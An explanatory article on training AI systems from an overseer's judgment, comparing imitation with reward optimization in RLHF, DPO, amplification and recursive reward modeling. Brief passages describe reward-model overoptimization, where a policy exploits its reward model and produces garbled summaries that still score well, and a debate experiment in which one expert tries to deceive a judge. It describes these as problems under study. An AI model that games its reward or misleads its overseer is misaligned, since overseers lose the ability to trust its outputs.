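# What changes when an oversight scheme moves from imitation to reward optimization

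## What are the two ways to train an AI from an overseer?

An oversight scheme trains an AI system from the judgment of an overseer, for tasks where no fixed rule separates good answers from bad ones. The overseer can be a person, a person working with AI tools, or another AI. The system being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that maps a situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is the text it receives and the action is the answer it writes. The policy is then a probability distribution over answers, and π(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x.

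An overseer can supply the training signal through imitation or reward optimization. In imitation, she writes answers herself, and training makes the policy more likely to produce answers like hers. In reward optimization, she scores the policy's answers, and training raises the scores. Larger procedures build on these two methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made ChatGPT possible, and amplification, a proposal for building a stronger overseer out of many copies of the current model.

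Imitation is the more common of the two, though people often don't call it that. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who labeled the photographs, and translation systems copy human translators. Reinforcement learning was the main exception then, but it is now a large part of how companies train language models, usually after a first stage of imitation.

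Summarization is a good running example because one team at OpenAI trained summarization models both ways. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used posts from Reddit, where posters often add a one- or two-sentence summary labeled "TL;DR".

### Imitation: raising the probability of the overseer's answer

The team kept 123,169 posts whose summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The overseers here were the posters, who had no idea they were overseeing anything. Training takes a post x and the poster's summary y, computes how probable that summary is under the current policy, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make it more probable. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

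loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The second form splits the summary into its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, each predicted from the post and the tokens before it. The logarithms are natural, so the loss is measured in nats. If the policy gives the poster's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 nats to the loss, and if the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6 nats.

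The loss depends only on the probability the AI assigns to what the overseer wrote, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a harmless synonym or to an invented fact.

### Reward optimization: raising the probability of whatever scores well

Now the policy writes the summary and the overseer returns a number, r(x, y). The goal is a high average score over the summaries that the policy itself produces. Ordinary training would differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters, but nobody can differentiate a person's opinion. The policy gradient gets around this:

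gradient of the average score = average of [ r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes summary y more probable. It depends only on the policy, so a computer can calculate it exactly. The score determines how far to move and whether to move along this direction or against it. The identity follows from ∇π = π ∇ log π, which turns a sum over every possible summary into an average over the summaries the policy sampled.

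In practice, trainers first subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each score. Suppose summaries of a post average 5, and the policy writes one that scores 7 and one that scores 3. Subtracting the average gives 2 and −2, so the update makes the first summary more likely and the second less likely, with equal weight on each. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. Stiennon and colleagues used a popular refinement, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy gains from moving far in a single update.

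Both methods move the parameters along ∇ log π(y | x). Imitation takes y from the overseer and always gives it a weight of one, while reward optimization takes y from the policy and weights it by its score.

### The reward model

Reward optimization needs many scores. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about a million training episodes, each ending in one summary and one score. Collecting just 64,832 judgments from human labelers took thousands of hours. So the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' judgments, and used its predictions as the scores for training the policy.

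For this purpose, the labelers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one, rather than giving each a mark out of ten. The method came from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which a human overseer compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models.

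To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

When the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. A wins 73% of the time with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise gives the odds of a win.

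Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices most probable. For each pair, the loss is −log P(the chosen answer preferred to the rejected one). If the model scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13 when the labeler chose A and 2.13 when the labeler chose B, and the correction is larger in the second case. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues chose the constant that made the average score of the posters' own summaries 0.

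### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, and the true reward is the quality that score is supposed to represent. In the summarization project, the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment. They hired labelers as a proxy for that judgment, then trained a reward model as a proxy for the labelers.

Labelers' ratings can differ from researchers' judgments, and a reward model can score the worse of two summaries higher. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. Stiennon and colleagues later tested reward models on altered summaries. In one test, they took posters' summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end, which made the summaries worse. The smaller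 of two reward models scored the worse version higher in about 66% of pairs, and the larger one did so in about 26%.

Measuring the true reward requires new human judgments, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a large reward model and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They called the large model's score the "gold" reward, a term still in use. The gold reward is the true reward only by definition, but using it lets an experimenter compute both the true reward and the smaller model's score for every answer.

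### KL divergence: how far apart two policies are

Comparing policies calls for a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

It is zero when the distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result.

If an overseer opens half her summaries with the poster's question and half with the backstory, and a policy opens with the question 99% of the time, then D(overseer ‖ policy) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats, and D(policy ‖ overseer) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.64 nats. If the policy never opened with the backstory, D(overseer ‖ policy) would be infinite, while D(policy ‖ overseer) would rise only to log 2, or 0.69 nats.

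The forward divergence, with the target distribution first, becomes large when the policy gives too little probability to something the target does. The reverse divergence, with the policy first, becomes large when the policy does something the target rarely does.

Each training method corresponds to one direction, as Lambert sets out. The cross-entropy loss equals the forward divergence from the overseer's answers to the policy, plus a constant that training cannot affect. Imitation therefore pulls the policy toward covering everything the overseer does. Reward optimization for language models usually comes with a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀, so that training maximizes

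average score − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Maximizing this is the same as minimizing the reverse divergence from the policy to a particular target:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The target is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their final policies. At that setting, scoring half a point higher multiplies a summary's odds over another by exp(10), or about 22,000. A finite training run may not reach this target.

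Some recent methods combine elements of both. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answers, as in reward optimization, but it is trained to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each token. Lambert describes several 2026 models whose developers trained separate specialists, largely by reinforcement learning, and then used on-policy distillation to merge them into one student. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

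### Best-of-n: optimization without training

Best-of-n sampling optimizes reward without changing the policy's parameters. The policy generates n answers to the same input, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The whole procedure behaves like a new policy that favors high-scoring answers, more strongly as n increases.

Its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula:

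D(best-of-n ‖ original) = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by replacing each answer with its rank under the reward model, a number u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Under the original policy, u is uniform. The highest of n independent draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and putting the two densities into the definition of KL gives the formula. Swapping them gives n − 1 − log n, which matches the bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

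| n | D(best-of-n ‖ original), nats | D(original ‖ best-of-n), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 58.8 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 504.8 |

The second column grows slowly because best-of-n only returns answers the original policy could have produced. The third grows fast because best-of-n almost never selects the original policy's worse answers.

For years, papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound, and that it is close to the real value when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. If only two answers are possible and both are equally likely, the real divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is, while the formula's value keeps increasing. For whole summaries, where repeats are rare, the formula is accurate enough at moderate n.

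Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much farther from its starting point than best-of-n does. The final summarization policies ended up 14 and 18 nats of KL divergence away, and by the formula best-of-n would need over three million samples per post to reach 14. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare different methods, since a policy can also drift in ways that don't affect its score. The sample count therefore doesn't measure how much more optimized these policies are.

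### Where each method looks for answers

The overseer's demonstrations set the limit for imitation. An imitating policy does write things she never wrote, because it is given new posts and makes its own mistakes. But the training signal never favors an answer for being better than hers. A policy that matched her exactly would have the lowest possible loss, so training would not improve it further.

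Reward optimization has no such stopping point. The policy tries answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not any person ever wrote or imagined something similar. The overseer influences the policy only through these scores, even for answers she never considered when she made her comparisons. Some of those answers are better summaries than she would have written. Others score well only because the reward model overrates them. In an example from OpenAI, a policy pushed too hard against its reward model summarized a 28-year-old man's question about whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

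## How do amplification, reward modeling and RLHF run in each version?

One person can write or judge a summary of a Reddit post, but she may be unable to do either well for a harder task, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for such tasks, and both give the overseer help from AI models, which basic RLHF does not. All three schemes can train a policy on the overseer's answers or on her scores, and RLHF normally does both in turn.

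### Amplification with imitation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that an overseer H split a hard question into easier ones and pass them to copies of the model in training, X. H and the copies together form the amplified overseer, and X learns from its answers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. Draw a question. H asks a subquestion, gets X's answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes a final answer. Record every step.
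2. Train a second model, the human predictor H′, to imitate H's decisions: which subquestion to ask next, and what to answer at the end.
3. Draw many more questions and let H′ take H's place, working with copies of X. Record each question with its final answer.
4. Train X by supervised learning to go straight from the question to that answer.

In the last step, distillation, one fast model learns to do the work of a slow team. The human predictor, H′, saves labor because H only has to show how to split questions and combine answers. H′ can then generate as much training data as X needs.

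At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions she could manage alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X already gets right. Throughout training, X learns from answers slightly better than its own, and those answers improve as X does.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hard-coded algorithm in the role of H. In one task, X received a permutation of up to 64 items (a fixed way of shuffling them) and had to output an item's position after k shuffles. The algorithm could look up only the result of a single shuffle. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, it queried X for the position after 10, then for where an item starting in that position would be after another 10. The other tasks were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over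 a wildcard pattern, measuring distances in a graph, and finding the root of a tree.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. The supervised model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition algorithm, depending on the task. On the permutation task, X was always less accurate than the amplified overseer it was copying. The overseer was slightly less accurate on a hard question than X was on the easier ones, because answering a hard question correctly required several correct subanswers.

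These results are good evidence that the loop can work without being given correct answers or an external reward. But Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the results provide no evidence that people can split up real questions usefully.

Recent work on self-distillation uses much the same loop. In *ReSAIL* (2026), a language model agent with extra information during training acts as the teacher, the same model learns to behave that way without the information, and the updated model becomes the next teacher. The model must stay good at using the extra information while it learns to do without it, so the method adds a component that preserves this skill across cycles. Amplification has a similar requirement, because each new X must also be a useful assistant.

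### Amplification with approval

Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would replace supervised learning with a reward function learned from the amplified overseer. In its simplest form, the approval version runs like this:

1. Draw a question. X writes an answer.
2. The overseer, with help from copies of X, considers a different question: how good is this answer? She returns a score.
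3. Update X with the policy gradient.
4. Repeat, using the updated X both to write answers and to help the overseer judge them.

The overseer scores only the finished answer, and X gets no reward from later questions. Reinforcement learning is still useful because X writes the answer one token at a time and has to learn all of those choices from a single score.

The two versions are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes an "imitation" update in which the amplified overseer rates many sampled answers and X, the model being trained, learns to reproduce the highest-rated one. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is reinforcement learning by random search, since any reward function could replace the ratings. For Shah, imitation would mean asking the amplified overseer the original question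 and training X on its answer.

William_S replied that an overseer whom X imitates can run such a search herself. That seems right. If she picks each answer by generating thousands and keeping the one that scores best, a perfect imitator's answers will reflect that selection, although imitation adds no further selection.

### What perfect training would produce

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification trains M to match Amp(M), so training would be complete if M = Amp(M).

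Suppose that the human may ask three subquestions and that every round of imitation is perfect. The first model stands in for one human working alone, the second for a human who consults three others (four humans in all), the third for 13 humans, and the tenth for 29,524. The fixed point is an endless tree of humans consulting humans, which Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The method aims at HCH, but no real run reaches it because that would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

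Approval-based amplification trains M to maximize the approval of Amp(M), and its ideal end point is a different tree from HCH. The top model's answers score as highly as possible with a human who consults an earlier model, whose answers score as highly as possible with a human who consults a still earlier one, and so on. Humans judge at every level, but models that maximize approval produce both the answers and the advice the humans rely on to judge them. Hubinger finds it harder to give any guarantee about this tree than about HCH.

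Maximizing reward still leads to HCH if the human decides what she would have answered before she sees the model's answer, and then scores the model by how close it came. Otherwise, the end points differ because an overseer who scores by approval can give a high score to an answer she would never have written.

### From answering questions to judging answers

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a similar change in experiments with people. Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to break open-ended thinking into small tasks, using human participants in roles it hoped to automate later. In its early experiments, called factored generation, participants split a task into easier tasks, passed those on, and assembled the results. A participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, for example. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up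 the work of judging an answer. For the noun task, they would now decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Ought switched partly because evaluation defines a reward function, which a model can be trained to maximize.

The new experiments used reading comprehension:

1. A judge gets a question about a music review from the website Pitchfork, such as what the reviewer thinks of the album. She can read at most 650 characters, so she never sees the whole review.
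2. Two experts who can read all of it offer competing answers. One is honest and the other is trying to trick her. Neither can misquote the text.
3. She may ask up to six follow-up questions. The experts give competing answers to each, and another judge decides between them in the same way.
4. The process ends when judges at the bottom choose without asking anything further, and the first judge then picks an answer.

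By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In one tree of questions, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. A later experiment on judging arguments (Ought, 2020) was more encouraging. Judges with no decomposition did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, while judges with one or two levels of decomposition did better than chance. In these experiments Ought tested whether an overseer could judge well with this kind of help, and did not train a model on her verdicts.

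### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, considered both an imitation version and a reward-optimization version. The imitation version, which they called imitating expert reasoning, is close to imitative amplification. For example, to estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert asks what the population is, how many pineapples a Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. A model learns to copy these steps, and a second model can learn to predict the final answer without them.

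They preferred recursive reward modeling, in which the human only evaluates:

1. Give feedback on the behavior of an agent A₁. Fit a reward model to the feedback and train A₁ against it with reinforcement learning. The feedback continues throughout.
2. Choose a harder task for a second agent, A₂. Use A₁ to help evaluate what A₂ does.
3. Fit a new reward model to these assisted judgments and train A₂ against it.
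4. Continue in the same way, with each agent helping to evaluate the next.

Suppose the final agent's task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading and grading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the assistants learn them through reward modeling too. Together, the jobs have to cover every aspect of the novel. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation leaves one out, the final agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

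In Hubinger's terms, this is amplification with reward modeling as the distillation step. The ideal end point is a tree of humans interspersed with models that maximize learned rewards, similar to the approval tree. Approval-based amplification rewards each answer separately, whereas a learned reward can cover a long sequence of actions, so an agent can learn to take actions whose benefits come later.

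Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried both kinds of training on a real task. Their team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words:

1. A fixed algorithm cuts the book into passages. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book.
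2. The trainers pick one summarization task from this tree. Its input is either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries.
3. For imitation, a labeler writes a summary of that input, and the model learns to reproduce it.
4. For reward optimization, the model writes two summaries and the labeler picks the better one. The rest follows the method that OpenAI had used for Reddit posts.

The AI help comes from the lower-level summaries, which let a labeler write or judge a summary of a long stretch of a book she hasn't read. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modeling, although their decomposition was fixed and they never distilled the whole tree into one model.

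On 40 popular books from 2020, the largest models did significantly better with reinforcement learning than with imitation alone, though they remained well below human summarizers. Some mistakes came from the decomposition, which both versions shared. For example, the model summarized a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand as a marriage proposal. It received only that passage, without the rest of the chapter, which makes clear that he wants a dance.

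### RLHF contains both versions

The standard RLHF pipeline for chat models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, with a team of about 40 contractors as overseers:

1. Demonstrations: for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, labelers wrote the answers they wanted. GPT-3 learned to reproduce them.
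2. Comparisons: for about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.
3. Reward model: a network with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the labelers' choices from these pairs.
4. Optimization: PPO trained the policy from the first step to score highly on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, with a penalty on KL divergence from that starting policy.

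The first step is imitation, and the rest are reward optimization. The trainers can repeat the last three steps, collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. In practice, most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from policies trained only on demonstrations.

The two methods also mix within each stage. The imitation stage ran for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although the model's predictions of new demonstrations stopped improving after one. Ouyang and colleagues kept going because further training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They also chose the final imitation policy by its reward-model score, so some reward optimization happened before PPO began. In the main version of InstructGPT, the PPO stage included some imitation. Its training objective also rewarded the policy for giving high probability to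 ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, to keep it from getting worse at other language tasks.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp( r(x, y) / β ). RLHF starts with a reward r and looks for π*. DPO runs the formula backward, from a policy to the reward for which that policy would be ideal:

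r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the ideal policy's probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is an implied reward that anyone can calculate from two probabilities:

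r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

An answer's implied reward, r̂, is high if training has made the answer more probable than it was at the start. The loss is the usual reward-model loss, with r̂ as the score.

The procedure is then short:

1. Collect pairs of answers, ideally sampled from the starting policy, and have the overseer choose the better one in each.
2. Compute each answer's probability under the current policy and under the starting policy.
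3. Adjust the current policy to lower the loss, and repeat over the fixed set of pairs.

Like supervised learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed dataset and a simple loss, with no sampling during training. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer, as imitation would, but also lowers the probability of the rejected one. It weights each pair by how wrong the implied rewards are, so a pair that the policy ranks correctly by two points gets a weight of 0.12, and one that it ranks wrongly by two points gets 0.88. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that several later studies have described the gradient as a weighted supervised loss plus a negative reinforcement signal.

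Unlike imitation, DPO does not aim to reproduce the chosen answers. Suppose the overseer prefers A to B 73% of the time, which is a reward difference of 1 under Bradley–Terry. An imitator of the overseer's choices would pick A 73% of the time, but with β set to 0.1, a DPO policy fits that preference only when it has multiplied the odds of A over B by exp(10), or about 22,000. The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

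Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this implied form can represent any reward that Bradley–Terry can distinguish. With a perfect fit, DPO and RLHF would reach the same policy. In practice they can differ, because RLHF scores new answers from the current policy while basic DPO learns only from its fixed pairs. Both optimize a reward inferred from the overseer's comparisons, so both can overoptimize it.

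Current pipelines combine these parts freely. The Tülu 3 recipe, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, consists of imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a fixed program checks the answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also includes online DPO, which compares new answers that the model generates during training. For open-ended questions that no program can check, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a public, learned reward model. The Rufus-Air developers call this stage RLHF, although they collected no new human judgments and relied on whatever human feedback went into the reward model.

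### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the overseer supplies | What training optimizes | Ideal end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Answers, written with help from copies of the model | The probability of those answers | HCH: a tree of humans consulting humans |
| Approval-based amplification | Scores, given with help from copies of the model | The average score | Humans interspersed with models that maximize approval |
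| Recursive reward modeling | Feedback on behavior, given with help from earlier agents | The score from a reward model fitted to that feedback | Humans interspersed with models that maximize learned rewards |
| RLHF, first stage | Demonstrations | The probability of the demonstrations | A policy that answers as the overseer does |
| RLHF, later stages | Comparisons | The reward model's score, minus a KL penalty | The starting policy, reweighted toward high-scoring answers |
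| DPO | Comparisons | The probability of the overseer's choices under the implied reward | The same reweighted policy, if the implied reward fits perfectly |

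## Why move from imitation to rewards, and what is gained?

Ought switched from having people write answers to having them judge answers, and Leike and colleagues preferred recursive reward modeling to copying an expert's reasoning. Both moves gave up an advantage of imitation. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano described the appeal of a "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and does that. It would never plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. But he concluded the approach was seriously flawed, because a machine that matches people at some things and not at others can't copy them exactly and may copy them badly.

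### The robot that can't copy its teacher

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5% of the time. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

We would like the robot to stack slowly. But she never stacks slowly, so the only behavior the two have in common is failure. KL divergence makes the problem precise:

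| Robot's policy | D(robot ‖ human) | D(human ‖ robot) | Towers left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | ln 20, about 3 nats | infinite | 0% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | infinite | 95% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 100% |

When the robot's distribution comes first in the divergence, a robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × log(1/0.05) = ln 20, because the human fails 5% of the time. If the robot ever stacks slowly, even once in a million tries, the divergence is infinite, because the sum includes a term that divides by the human's probability of stacking slowly, which is zero. The robot that always fails is therefore the best copy by this measure.

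When the human's distribution comes first, the divergence is infinite for every policy, because the human usually stacks quickly and the robot never does. Ordinary imitation minimizes the divergence in this direction, so here it gives the robot no guidance. Even if the robot had stacked quickly by luck once in a thousand tries, the divergence would still be lower for a policy that otherwise always failed. It would be 6.36 nats for that policy, and 6.51 nats for one that failed only 5% of the time and otherwise stacked slowly.

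The result depends on how finely we describe the behavior. If we recorded only whether the tower stood, a robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time and failed 5% would be a perfect copy, even though it would be failing on purpose. We could also choose a measure of distance that treats a slow success as close to a quick one. Such a measure is easy to choose for blocks, but there is no obvious one for written answers. Deciding which departures from the demonstration matter is already much of the work of writing a reward function.

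A reward avoids the problem. If the teacher gives 1 point for a quick tower, 0.8 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse, training will push the robot toward stacking slowly every time. Christiano called maximizing reward this way a sensible response, and the only one researchers really understood at the time. The reward could also measure how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior, which keeps imitation as the goal and changes only the method.

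### When the overseer outgrows the student

One objection to training AI to copy people is that people aren't very good at many tasks. Christiano's answer was to copy a person who has AI help, a method called imitative amplification. The overseer gets stronger every round, so a student network of fixed size will eventually lack the capacity to imitate it.

Suppose such an overseer estimates the ridership of a proposed transit line by consulting hundreds of assistants, and her figures are always accurate to the nearest thousand. The student can't do this calculation. Its most useful answer would be a rough range with a warning about the uncertainty, but the overseer never writes rough ranges. Training the student to copy her will teach it to produce equally precise figures that are often wrong. An overseer who scores answers can give partial credit for a rough range and no credit for a wrong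 figure.

A student may fall short of the overseer because its network lacks capacity, because it has too little training data, or because training gets stuck before reaching a policy the network could represent. So the block-stacking problem can arise well before the overseer becomes superhuman.

Wei Dai, who questioned the move away from imitation, suggested that the overseer could simplify her teaching, as an adult does with a child. She could find the right level by trial and error, making the demonstrations harder, backing off if the student stops learning well, and trying another way of doing the task. In the block example, she would slow down until the robot could keep up. Dai suspected that problems like this would be easier to fix than a reward that a strong optimizer can game.

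With imitation, the teacher has to find a method within the student's abilities, which, as Christiano had already noted, may be harder than doing the task. She has to understand what the student can do, and nobody understands that very well for a neural network. With rewards she doesn't need to know, because the student's own attempts show what it can do and she only has to rank them. Researchers have proposed ways to train overseers to be easy to imitate, but this difficulty is still a reason to prefer rewards when the overseer is much more capable than the student.

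### Judging can be easier than doing

Many people who couldn't write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one. For such tasks, the overseer's scores can carry information that her demonstrations can't. Similarly, a network may need fewer examples to learn to recognize a good answer than to learn to write one.

Judging work can be harder than producing it. An artist can make a derivative picture by copying one existing image, but a judge has to compare the picture with every existing image to be sure it is original. Christiano used this example to show that a score can mislead even when the judge is more capable than the artist, because only the artist knows how the picture was made. The case for rewards is strongest where a judge can check an answer without knowing how it was produced.

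### Errors that compound over long tasks

Imitation is also weak on tasks that take many steps, because one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, a student driver who has only watched a perfect driver has never seen the car drift toward the curb, so her first small mistake puts her in a situation the lessons didn't cover.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem as

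J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a run, π* is the expert, T is the number of steps, and ε is the copier's average error rate in situations the expert reaches. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The square arises because one mistake can ruin every step from then on. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, mistakes would cost 0.1 on average if each affected only its own step. If one mistake ruins all the remaining steps too, and mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected cost is about 5. If they all come at the first step, the copier has a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, and the expected cost is 10, which is T²ε.

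Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The student runs its own policy, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. The student's shortfall relative to the expert then grows like uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the student itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If the car has gone off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger gives no improvement.

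DAgger is a form of imitation that reduces compounding errors by training the policy on situations that it reaches itself. Compounding errors are therefore an argument against copying a fixed set of demonstrations, but they don't show that an overseer has to score anything. Reward optimization shares DAgger's advantage because it also trains the policy on situations that it reaches itself.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without additional assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that behavior cloning, the robotics term for imitation by supervised learning, does avoid it under realistic assumptions. These are that training uses the cross-entropy loss, that the same network acts at every step, and that this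 network can represent the expert's policy. If the total reward for a run is also bounded, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. If rewards accumulate at every step, the number grows in proportion to the length for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, but it can still grow quadratically for an expert who acts partly at random.

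Cross-entropy loss helps because a low total means that complete answers resemble the expert's, not just individual steps. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, models trained to copy the expert did no worse relative to it on longer runs. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

Language models meet the first two assumptions. The last one, that the student can represent the expert, fails when an amplified overseer outgrows the student. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) showed that errors can then grow with length again, and that although some algorithm could always avoid this, efficient ones can only reduce it up to a point. The capacity gap can therefore make the student's closest copy of the expert a bad one, and it also removes the guarantee against compounding errors.

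Imitation errors can grow faster in robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the angle of a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) found that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with task length in this setting, even in systems that look harmless. With discrete tokens, errors grow at most polynomially. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth in some systems.

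These theorems don't show how language models fail on long tasks in practice. A simple model assumes that an agent has an independent chance of error at each step. Under this assumption, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats this model as a useful baseline, not an established law. Coding agents often show signs of trouble before they fail, and failures cluster at particular stages, so runs tend to either go well or go badly off course.

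Reward optimization doesn't eliminate the problem either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) studied models that learn single skills and must then chain them together. Its bound on errors multiplies the error rate on single skills by a factor that depends on how well the training situations cover those that arise in the chain. Even when the two match perfectly, this factor equals the number of steps, so the bound grows linearly, as it does for DAgger in good conditions.

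### Reddit summaries

In the Reddit experiment, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. Labelers preferred the summaries of a reward-trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time.

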